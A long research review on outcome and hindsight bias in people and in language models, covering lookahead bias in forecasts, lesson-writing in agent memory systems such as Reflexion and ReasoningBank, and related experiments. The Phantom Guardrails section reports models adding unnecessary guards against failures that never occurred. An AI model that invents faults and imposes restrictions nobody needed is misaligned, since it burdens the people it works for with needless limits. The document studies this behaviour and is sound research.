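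Recent attempts to repeat this work have produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias. FORRT's replication atlas lists a 2025 attempt by Seda and colleagues as a failure, and that team concluded that Fischhoff's experiment had low replicability. The disagreement is about one set of materials from 1975, and other researchers have found hindsight bias with very different material, including medical diagnoses and labor disputes.

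Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people judged how likely the first result of a scientific experiment was to recur. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 participants. This form of the bias affects predictions, since someone who sees a result once and finds it unsurprising may expect it to happen again more often than the evidence supports.

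### Why results affect the verdict

In the roulette, card and dice studies, everyone had the same information and the rest was chance. This makes it hard to defend these judgments as reasonable by arguing that people use the result to infer something the decision maker knew. In the card study, the correct inference would even have favored the student who lost.

Participants may still have doubted the odds in the descriptions. Baron and Hershey reply that the judgment is biased even then, if the person has no good reason for the doubt. The reply is stronger for a fair die than for heart surgery, because real patients differ in ways that a single percentage does not reflect.

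People might also judge decisions by their results out of habit, because doing so makes sense when they cannot see how much effort or thought went into a decision. Brownback and Kuhn discuss a 2013 proposal by Gurdal and colleagues that people in such experiments respond as though effort and thought were still hidden, as they are in more familiar situations. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest that people apply a generally good rule where it no longer holds. None of the studies rules out this explanation, which would make the habit reasonable but its use in these experiments a mistake.

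Brownback and Kuhn's outsiders had lost no money but were just as biased as the players who had, which counts against disappointment as the explanation. It also counts against envy. An unlucky roll leaves Blue poorer than Green, which might make Blue want to even things out, but the outsiders were poorer than both players whatever the roll. Blue players who had won, and were richer than Green, still imposed an average penalty of $0.40. These comparisons do not rule out the possibility that the outsiders felt sorry for Blue.

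Blame is harder to separate from a judgment of the decision. Many people think blame should depend on consequences, and legal penalties often do. Brownback and Kuhn note that Oregon's minimum sentence is 10 years for attempted aggravated murder and 25 years for murder. A participant who penalizes an unlucky player may likewise believe that what people deserve depends on results, without thinking that the player chose badly. Penalties are therefore weaker evidence of outcome bias than ratings of the thinking behind a decision, which Baron and Hershey asked for.

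Aiyer and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by asking participants how responsible the physician or patient was for the decision. If people look for someone to blame after a bad result, they should assign more responsibility after a failure. Participants instead assigned more after a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.51). Responsibility also did not help explain the difference in the ratings.

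A different explanation is hindsight bias, in which knowing the result changes what people think anyone could have known beforehand. Fischhoff's second and third experiments support this for probability estimates. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 reflection on the original paper, attributes the bias to people not realizing how much an event has changed their perception of the world. Hindsight bias could explain much of what the anesthesiologists did, since they had to judge for themselves how foreseeable the injury was.

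It explains less when the odds are explicit. Aiyer and colleagues' participants had correctly reported the 8% death rate just before rating the decision. Even so, some may have felt that a sensible person would have seen the failure coming. After a failure, participants were less inclined to think that most people would have chosen the operation, and in an exploratory analysis this accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues treat the figure as preliminary.

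Some people also seem to think of luck as part of a person's character. One of Baron and Hershey's students wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) found more generally that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

Brownback and Kuhn measured this kind of belief directly. They showed a new group of outsiders one round of the game and paid them a $1 bonus for correctly guessing how many numbers the Green player had bought on average over all 13 rounds. The outsiders could see what Green had bought in that round, but they still guessed lower when the roll had been unlucky, by as much as if Green's effort had been 0.25 standard deviations lower. If these beliefs fully explained the penalties, bad luck should have had the same weight relative to effort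 in the guesses and the penalties. Its relative weight was more than five times as large in the penalties, so the belief that unlucky people are lazier probably explains only a small part of why they were punished.

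## Whether language models judge with hindsight

In the experiments on people, experimenters had to tell the participants how things had turned out. A language model may already have that information, because its training text often covers both a past decision and what followed. Three effects can look like hindsight in a model. A result included in the prompt may change how the model judges the earlier decision. A model asked to decide as if it were some past date may use information from its training about later events. And a model that makes the same choice many times in one session may put too much weight on its latest result.

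### When the prompt contains the result

The evidence for large effects comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated Kneer and Skoczeń's legal experiment, using GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. The paper illustrates the problem with two friends who drive home equally drunk. People tend to judge the one who hits a pedestrian more harshly than the one who gets home safely.

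Each model read about someone's conduct and estimated how likely it was to end badly. The model then learned the outcome and answered six questions. Two were about how probable the harm had been and how much reason the person had to expect no harm. The other four were about recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

In the original experiment, people who learned of a bad ending gave harsher answers on every question except recklessness, by more than 0.46 standard deviations each. Answers from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 shifted on all six questions, by between 1.43 and 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini Pro's answers shifted clearly only on the two probability questions, though just 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

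These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people. The models' answers varied only about half as much as people's, so the same gap in rating points is nearly twice as large when measured in standard deviations. As with people, answers about blame and punishment are weak evidence of bias. The probability answers are stronger evidence, because each model could see its own earlier estimate and still gave a different one.

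In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing a patient's later data affects a model's judgment. Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that they found judgments shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight.

Jhang's own experiment, by contrast, did not find hindsight bias in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or either tested setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked each question in a fresh session. The model estimated how likely an outcome was in one version, and in another it was told that the outcome had happened but asked to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher, but for these models it was slightly lower on average.

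Jhang does not identify the cause. The situations come from a public dataset, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the wording of the question may also have affected the results. Dropping the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 percentage points. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised the measured shift in Gemini, at its higher setting, by about 4.5 points. The effect is so small that even its direction may depend on the format of the question.

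There appears to be no published test of Baron and Hershey's cases on a current model, which is the main gap in this research. Jhang's experiment and an older paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), both measure hindsight bias rather than outcome bias. The older paper's hindsight test checks whether a model's estimates move toward a true value once the model has seen it.

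Such a test would be easy to run with a variant of the bypass case in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their survey answers. In this variant, the operation that succeeded carried an 8% risk of death, while the one that failed carried only a 2% risk. People rated the decision 1.66 after the success and 0.88 after the failure, even though the stated odds made the second decision better. A model free of outcome bias should give the higher rating to the decision with the 2% risk.

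### When the result is in the training data

Deleting the result from a case file does not help if the model learned it in training. In July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its share price rose as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

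The researchers repeated the query for many companies and dates. The model often gave a direction for dates in the years before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost always answered that it did not know for dates in the year after. Recall also affected forecasts that were supposed to be based on the news. When the model read a headline and predicted the next day's return, its predictions matched actual returns more closely on dates it seemed to remember. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the relationship between predicted and actual returns by about a third. After the training cutoff, recall no longer made a detectable difference.

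*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) audited 15 models from seven companies to find out what triggers their knowledge of later events. Each model received monthly snapshots of American economic data, limited to what was public at the time, and proposed eight market hypotheses for each month. Jia compared the share of pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, including September 2008 and March 2020, with the share in the calm years 2013, 2014 and 2017.

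Some difference between crisis and calm months is reasonable, because the data looked worse in a crisis. Jia ran the same snapshots with the date removed, and again with only the date added back. If adding the date widened the gap, the model was using knowledge that the data did not contain. The gap widened in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models where it could be measured. In one 2026 model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, it widened by 19 percentage points.

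Jia also put false dates, five and a half years off, on real data. Many models' answers followed the false date instead of the data. The effect was strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. The models had apparently learned what a period was like and did not need to recall what the market did in a given month. In the four models that Jia examined more closely, dates whose results the model could recall did not make its answers more pessimistic unless they fell in a crisis.

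Larger models were not more prone to this date effect. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not show it, while a 2026 Qwen model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time did. A similar Qwen model from 2025 showed no clear effect. Jia cannot tell whether the newer models' training methods or their more recent training text made the difference.

Removing the date does not fully fix the problem. In GPT-5.4-mini, other details that hinted at the period widened the gap more than the date did, adding 19 points even when the date was already present. The companies' stated training cutoffs are also only approximate. Recall of market results stopped up to eight months before the official cutoff for some models and continued a month past it for one.

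The size of the date effect is also sensitive to how the model is run. When Jia ran the same Qwen3.6-27B at a higher numerical precision, the effect fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the evidence concerns American stock market predictions, although all three models tested in a smaller check on Treasury bond yields also showed a date effect.

### Learning rules from historical cases

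Suppose a rule-learning pipeline replays old investment decisions. An agent reads the data for September 2008, sells its shares and avoids the crash. A model then writes a lesson that attributes the sale to rising unemployment, although the agent would have kept the shares if the same data had been dated 2013. The lesson looks successful on every crisis in the model's training data but may be useless in the next one.

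Jia cites an audit by Li and colleagues (2025) of five systems for building trading agents. The agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure returns relative to volatility, fell by 51% to 62% in periods after the models' training cutoffs.

Training knowledge also undermines the judge stage. A decision-quality review may hide the result from the reviewer, but a model that learned about the 2008 crash in training is not blind to it. Telling the model to ignore what it learned is unreliable. In another study that Jia cites, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to ignore everything after a given date, and a 52% performance gap remained between models following this instruction and models that actually lacked the later knowledge.

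The wording of a case can reflect hindsight even if no model saw the case in training. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) had four models diagnose 1,053 emergency patients from different versions of their records. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given roughly what staff had on arrival: the main complaint, vital signs and medical history. They were right 39.7% of the time with summaries of the kind that benchmark builders write from hospital records, and 45.3% with histories from the discharge notes, which doctors had written after they knew the diagnosis.

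Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all the scores but left the gap unchanged. The later texts still contained words that hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut). The patient may have reported this on arrival, or the writer of the text may have selected it because it fit the diagnosis. The hospital database has no bedside notes to show which happened, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

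The right questions are also easier to identify once the file is complete. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 diagnosed patients by requesting one piece of information at a time. After three requests, it was right in 33% of 181 cases. When the same model saw the whole file, without the diagnosis, and picked the three most useful facts, those facts led to a correct diagnosis in 73% of cases. Some of the earlier requests had produced nothing new, but the gap was still 30 percentage points when the number of facts was equal.

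In nearly two-thirds of the cases, the model did not uncover within six requests the fact it later ranked first. A reviewer who had read the whole file might call it careless not to ask for that fact, even though the same model did not ask for it when it lacked the file. Ling included only cases that the model could diagnose from the full file, so the percentages do not measure its accuracy on patients in general.

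### Reacting to the latest result

An agent can also give too much weight to a result it has just seen. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people choose between two options in each of 100 rounds. After each round, the player saw the payoffs of both options.

In one game, one of two options paid out each round, with equal chances. Option A paid 6 and option B paid 9, so B was better on average (4.5 against 3), and the last result didn't help predict the next. When the models received their history as a running conversation, they always chose the option that had just paid out, so they picked B only about half the time and earned about 3.75 a round. People followed the last result in 58% of rounds and chose B in 65%. Listing the full history in every prompt helped the models only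 a little, since they still followed the last result in 87% or 88% of rounds.

The models' reactions did not last. Another game offered a choice between nothing and a gamble that usually won 1 but lost 10 one time in ten. Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble, but a round later they were taking it again almost as if the loss had never happened. People's caution faded over about three rounds and then grew again, peaking 12 to 15 rounds after the loss. A loss had very little effect on the models beyond their next choice, but a lesson stored for later sessions could prolong the reaction.

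Both models were small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. A quick reaction can also be correct. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which people and models learn whether to answer left or right to each of a series of made-up words. Occasionally, the rewarded answers switch without warning to a second fixed set. A player who has worked this out can infer from one surprising result that the answers to the other words have changed too. Sticking to the long-run record would then be a mistake, as it would be for the export agent if Ellery had broken down. The study reports that models and people behaved similarly on this task.

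A related error is to see a cause where there is none. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Invented names for the drugs and diseases did not lower the ratings, so knowledge of real medicines does not explain them.

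The test may overstate the error. Zero was the only correct answer, so any tendency to avoid the end of the scale counted as bias. Carro and colleagues also did not ask the models to reason step by step, and did not test people for comparison.

### When the odds are in the prompt

Models can discount luck very accurately when they are given the right figures. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) used data from an experiment in which workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images on ten pages. A rater saw a worker's score on one randomly chosen page and had to estimate the score for all ten. Some pages had shorter time limits than others, so a single page could be misleading. The rater also knew that workers averaged 42.5% and how widely their scores varied.

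GPT-5-mini moved its estimate just over halfway from the average toward the observed score. For a worker who got 80% of one page right, it estimated about 62% overall, very close to the Bayesian benchmark. Human raters gave the page a similar weight on average, but their individual ratings varied widely. They also added almost 10 points when the rating determined the worker's bonus. The model made smaller errors, and the bonus did not affect its estimates.

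The model did much worse without an objective standard. When Rilke and Sliwka asked it to sort the chief executives of large American companies into fifths by performance, it put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth. The typing task also differs from the bypass case, where the result deserves no weight, because one page is evidence of a worker's ability and deserves some.

The newer models Jhang tested were also nearly perfect at applying Bayes' rule to tables of figures. In one problem, a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the condition. Figures embedded in a story were harder, at least for the older GPT-4o mini, which was off by an average of 11 percentage points in a small pilot. When prompted to write down the starting odds and the effect of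 the evidence before answering, it was off by about 6 points.

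## How a result becomes a written lesson, and what chance does to it

In the typing experiment, a model had to turn one observed score into an estimate. Writing a lesson is a less precise task, and the wording of the request matters because developers can phrase it in a way that assumes the agent did something wrong.

### From Reflexion to ReasoningBank

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the run to show whether it failed. Another model then reads the run, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a short new reflection before the agent tries the same task again. The agent keeps only the last one to three reflections, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of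 attempts.

The method assumes that a failure comes from a wrong action. Shinn and colleagues describe an agent that can infer from a failure that a specific action led to later errors, and write down what it should have done instead. That assumption is fairly safe in ALFWorld, where each new attempt starts in the same room with the same objects.

Even there, the explanation can be wrong. In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on the same desk, picked up the mug, went to another desk that had no lamp, and failed. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the order of its search and concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it again picked up the mug first but succeeded because it stayed at the desk with the lamp. The reflection probably helped because it also recorded where the lamp was.

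In the programming experiments, the agent wrote its own tests to check its code, and some of those tests were wrong and rejected correct code. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 40% of the solutions that failed the agent's tests were correct. On another set, MBPP, the figure was 59%. Shinn and colleagues considered these false alarms less harmful than tests that pass incorrect code, because the agent may notice the faulty test while reflecting and keep its code. But to do so, the agent must conclude that its code was correct even though it failed the test.

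Reflection can make an agent's results worse when the agent doesn't know whether anything is wrong. In a further experiment, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the model alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with tests and reflection, but only 52% with reflection and no tests. Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its code already worked, so it kept making changes, some of them harmful.

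Researchers still build agents this way. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), the agent reflects after a score of zero and keeps at most three reflections.

Reflexion was designed for repeated attempts at one task. *ExpeL* (2023) extended the idea to new tasks. Its agent gathers experience on a set of training tasks and draws general insights from it. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) explains that ExpeL uses Reflexion to retry each task until it succeeds, then compares the successful and failed attempts.

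Such a comparison can expose a chance failure if the agent makes the same choice twice. If the export agent called Ellery again and the export went through, the two records would show the same decision with different results. But a reflection encourages the agent to change something before it retries. If it switched to Zanric and the export went through, switching would seem to be the solution. Allard and colleagues also point out that agents in practical use may not be able to retry a task.

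ReasoningBank, the five-stage pipeline described earlier, can write lessons after a single attempt. It uses one of two writing instructions, depending on whether the attempt was labelled a success or a failure. Under the failure instruction in the released code, which Nakayashiki reproduces, the system must "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then give lessons or strategies to prevent the failure in future. It should prefer concrete recovery procedures and may write up to three lessons.

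This failure instruction is written as if the record always contains the reason for the failure and different behavior could have prevented it. For the failed export, the most accurate lesson would be that the agent chose well and should choose the same way next time. A writer could give that answer without breaking the instruction, but one who follows it closely is unlikely to.

Using failures helped on average. Ouyang and colleagues' agent completed 46.5% of a set of online shopping tasks when its lessons came only from successes, and 49.7% when they also came from failures. An older method, Agent Workflow Memory, was designed to learn from successes alone, and its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when they added failures.

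They also tested how much errors in the success and failure labels matter. Their judge was right 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges of varying accuracy, the agent did about equally well anywhere between 70% and 90%, and best when every label was correct. The simulations do not show that the method can cope with chance failures. Even a perfect judge would label those as failures, and the mistake comes afterward, when the writer treats the failure as evidence of a poor choice.

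A variant of ReasoningBank makes several attempts at each task and compares them to write lessons. The best of five attempts succeeded on 55.1% of the shopping tasks, compared with 52.4% when the system wrote lessons from each attempt separately. Comparing attempts could reveal that the same choice sometimes works and sometimes fails, but these scores do not show whether it did.

### Instructions in two newer systems

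Two systems from 2026 have more detailed writing instructions, but these also assume that a failure calls for a correction. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions for an agent called ProactAgent. After a failure, the writer must produce one to three rules that will prevent it from happening again. The rules may state only the correct way to proceed, not why the earlier attempt failed, so a later reader cannot see that a rule came from, say, a single server error. A separate instruction for recording facts and experiences forbids an empty result and requires the writer to find something of value "even if minor".

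In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the writer extracts "WHAT WENT WRONG and THE FIX" from a failed run. When a batch contains both successes and failures, the writer looks for the earliest decision where they diverged and states a general rule to explain the difference. No such rule exists if the runs differed only in luck.

Their instructions include a safeguard, the "reshuffle test". The writer must consider whether a lesson would still hold if every object in the simulated house moved, or if the online shop replaced its whole catalog. This should exclude a lesson such as "the book is on the bed". It would not exclude "switch tools after a server error", which does not depend on where anything is, but even a general lesson like this can come from bad luck. The system also scores lessons by the results of the runs that use them and removes those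 that score poorly. A later section covers the problems with this scoring.

After a success, the writer is asked to look for the most surprising or non-obvious finding. This may be useful when an agent discovers a shortcut, but it could also draw attention to a lucky success, because an unreliable tool that happens to work is surprising too.

### A test with assigned results

To measure how chance affects a lesson, an experimenter has to keep the decision the same and change only the result. Nakayashiki looked for an earlier study that had done this with lessons written by models and found none.

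Nakayashiki's experiment used 256 synthetic tasks of the same form as the nightly export, each with a better and a worse tool. The log contained between 180 and 365 past runs of each tool, with success rates of 80% to 93% for the better one and 50% to 70% for the worse one. For every task, he scripted four versions of the previous run, in which the agent called either the better or the worse tool and the call either succeeded or failed. The failures were temporary errors that were no guide to the tool's future reliability.

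Each of 11 models wrote lessons from these runs using ReasoningBank's released instructions, which Nakayashiki adapted slightly to the new tasks. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and named the tool it would call first in the next run. The note could be the lesson from the previous run, a lesson from the version of that run with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact. A bare order to use the worse tool served as a further comparison. The sessions produced 90,084 valid answers.

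The table shows how often the models named the worse tool, averaged across all 11.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Hearing about a failure might make a model switch tools whatever the note contained. To allow for this, Nakayashiki took the difference between failure and success with the lesson and subtracted the same difference with the irrelevant note:

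(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson added no evidence about the tools, since the session already included the log and the fact that the previous run had failed. An ideal reader who knew where the lesson came from would have ignored it. But the models were told only that the notes came from earlier runs, so they may have treated a lesson as reflecting more experience than the log did.

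The failure lesson had almost no effect when the models learned that the better tool had succeeded in the previous run, and they named the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. This limits the damage from a single lesson. Over 240 nights, Ellery would fail about 38 times. If the export agent called Zanric on 11.6% of the nights after those failures, it would call it four or five times and cause about one extra failed export. An agent that followed the rule "Use Zanric for the nightly export" every night would cause about 57 extra failures. But the experiment covers one lesson read once, and real agents may read many lessons that build on one another.

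After a lucky success of the worse tool, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%). Nakayashiki warns against concluding that lucky successes are harmless. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note. The models could also see from the log that the other tool was better. Without a log, an agent would have less reason to doubt a lesson in favor of the tool that had just worked.

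The failure instruction may explain why chance failures had a much larger effect, since it prompts the writer to look for a fault and a remedy. But the scripted runs also differed in whether the agent explained its choice of tool. It cited the tool's reliability when it called the better tool and gave no reason when it called the worse one. The experiment cannot show how much this difference contributed.

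Much of the effect also came from cases where switching might have been defensible. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by 18.1 points in the half where it didn't. But the missing statement alone rarely made the models switch. When the note was irrelevant, they switched after only 0.4% of chance failures.

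### What the lessons said

Grok 4.7 wrote one lesson after a run in which the better of two software build tools had failed. Although failures were independent, according to the log, the model wrote that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check" and recommended switching tools at the first infrastructure error. A fresh session then chose the worse tool.

Given the same instruction after another chance failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure in about eight runs was to be expected and did not show that the choice was wrong. It advised the agent to keep using the better tool. So the instruction makes a bad lesson more likely, but not inevitable.

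Searching the lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have identified the harmful ones. Of the lessons Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after chance failures, 67% named the worse tool, but the model never chose that tool. None of Grok 4.7's lessons named it, including the one about building software, but Grok chose the worse tool 10.5% of the time.

Nakayashiki prints three lessons that led a model to choose the worse tool, including this one and the backup lesson described earlier. In all three cases, the model in the next session applied advice about switching tools within a run to its first choice in a new run. The model may have been wrong to recommend switching when it wrote the lesson, or it may have misapplied reasonable advice when it read the lesson. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

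It also cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure a second time. The session already included the information that the previous run had failed, and the lesson may have made that failure seem more important by repeating it. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that records the failure without interpretation or advice.

Two models that nearly always resisted a bare order to use the worse tool were still misled by their own lessons. Kimi K3 never obeyed the order, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers. But after a chance failure, their own lessons led Kimi K3 to the worse tool 12.5% of the time and Grok 4.7 10.5% of the time. A developer who tested an agent's memory only by planting false orders in it would have missed the problem in both models.

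### Two altered instructions

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the writing instructions. The first added a three-sentence note telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the result. The note also said that a single result does not by itself show whether a decision was right, and that the writer should recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound.

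The other change replaced the separate success and failure instructions with one neutral instruction, which also invited the writer to say so if nothing about the task needed to change.

The next table shows how often each model named the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | ReasoningBank's instruction | With decision-quality note | Neutral instruction with no-change option |
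|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
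| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The models varied widely around the average. Three never chose the worse tool, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in almost two in five cases. The decision-quality note eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash but made little difference to Kimi K3. Under a rule Nakayashiki had set in advance, the note reduced harm in three of the six models with a clear effect, and the neutral instruction did so in five.

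Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. In one lesson, the model had the decision-quality note, an instruction to judge the decision separately from the result, and still recommended switching tools after a failure, "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability".

The neutral instruction had a lower average than the note, but Nakayashiki did not plan a direct test of the two. The instruction also combined neutral wording with the option to change nothing, so it is unclear which was responsible.

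A more serious limitation is that neither remedy was tested on a failure that signaled a real change, because the better tool stayed better in every task. A writer that always recommended no change would have done very well in this experiment, but it would be dangerous if a tool had broken down. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a breakdown, two failures in a row were enough to judge Ellery about as unreliable as Zanric. A useful remedy would have to keep the agent from overreacting to the first failure without leading it to ignore the second, and whether either remedy can do this remains untested.

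### Guarding against a failure that never happened

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an instruction assumes there were failures when there were none. It focuses on the harness, the software around an agent, including its prompts, input checks and guardrails. Some systems have a language model read records of past runs and propose changes to the harness to prevent failures.

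The records in this experiment came from a simple board game, with each move labeled legal or illegal. The model could add up to four components to the harness. One repaired badly written moves, one added comments, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked "special-rule violations". The special-rule guard worked only against illegal castling, which the game could not produce, so the researchers had to insert an illegal castling move by hand to give the guard something to block.

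Five models each completed 12 runs with each type of record. The models added the special-rule guard in all 60 runs when the records contained a real violation, and in none when the records showed only legal moves with no noticeable pattern. When some games happened to repeat a square, the models added the guard in 15 of 60 runs, even though every move was still labeled legal. One model's explanation was that repeated moves to the same position "likely violate a special-rule".

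In these single proposals, the error occurred only when three conditions were present:

- The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games restrict repeated positions or moves to occupied squares. When Wang and colleagues planted a repeated square, the models added the guard in 13 of 60 runs. They never did so in 180 runs with patterns that resembled no common rule, such as moves along a diagonal or to the corners.
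- The model did not know whether the list of rules was complete. One sentence stating that the list was complete and the labels authoritative reduced the count from 15 to 0.
- The instruction presupposed failures. The original wording described the records as "failing games" and asked for changes to remove the failures. When the researchers instead asked for whatever guards the records justified, the count again fell to 0.

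The error occurred in 0 of 60 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 6%. The original 25% rate also averages over models that differed widely. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, Qwen3.7-Max for three and DeepSeek V4 Pro for one, while the other two models never made the error. Wang and colleagues later added three models, of which only one made the error, in 2 of its 12 runs.

Neutral wording did not always prevent the unnecessary guard when the models proposed changes repeatedly. Over four rounds, they could add guards but not remove them, and the system kept any change that did not lower the score. Although the models saw that the score was already perfect and the instruction did not mention failures, 11 of 60 sequences ended with the unnecessary guard. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never added it when making only one proposal, did so in 5 of 12 sequences. Wang and colleagues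 attribute this to the model's role, which was to keep adding.

The guard did no harm in the game because it had nothing to block, but for the same reason the score could never show that it was a mistake. Accepting a guard only if it prevented a confirmed failure kept this one out of all 60 sequences. That check would be harder to apply to a lesson from a chance failure, because the export really did fail, and Zanric might well have worked that night.

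Both experiments suggest that models are more likely to invent a fault when an instruction implies that there must be one. Wang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they changed the wording separately from everything else. But they studied how models chose among ready-made guards in one small game, while Nakayashiki studied free-form lessons and their effect on later decisions.

### When lessons from failures help

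Learning only from successes could keep a system from drawing lessons from chance failures, but it might also discard the most useful lessons. Allard and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5-mini in Gaia2, a simulated phone environment with 12 apps and 101 tools. The agent drew lessons from 244 tasks and then attempted 76 new ones that involved different contacts, files and calendar entries. For each new task, a model selected 20 relevant lessons. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

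| Lessons available | Search tasks | Execution tasks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| From successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| From failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| From both | 60.7% | 51.4% | 56.1% |

Lessons from failures were much more useful than lessons from successes on search tasks, where the agent had to find information. Over three runs of the 28 search tasks, the agent succeeded in 57 of 84 attempts with lessons from failures and in 40 with lessons from successes. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few tasks. Allard and colleagues think the lessons from failures helped the agent rule out strategies that do not work. On execution tasks, which require a series of actions, lessons from successes did slightly better, perhaps because they reinforced sequences that had worked before.

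This system's writing instruction assumes a mistake at least as strongly as ReasoningBank's does. After a failure, the writer must find "exactly where the logic failed or the tool was misused". The lessons may have helped anyway because many failures in such an environment reveal something lasting about the tools. In one case, the agent tried to send an email using people's names instead of their addresses, and the email tool rejected it. The resulting lesson, to look up the addresses first, will still apply next time.

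The diagnosis in that case was doubtful because the agent had already found the addresses and sent the email, so something else may have caused the task to fail. The lesson was still sound because it described how the tool works. A temporary server error provides no lasting information, and Nakayashiki designed all the failures in his study to be of this kind. Agents in real use will encounter both kinds of failure, but neither study estimates how often.

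Lessons helped less when the agent had to judge for itself whether it had succeeded. It judged correctly 70% of the time, and its success rate with lessons fell from 56.1% to 51.2%, which was still higher than without lessons. The drop suggests that labeling errors can matter more than they appeared to in ReasoningBank's simulations, although the two systems and their tasks were different.

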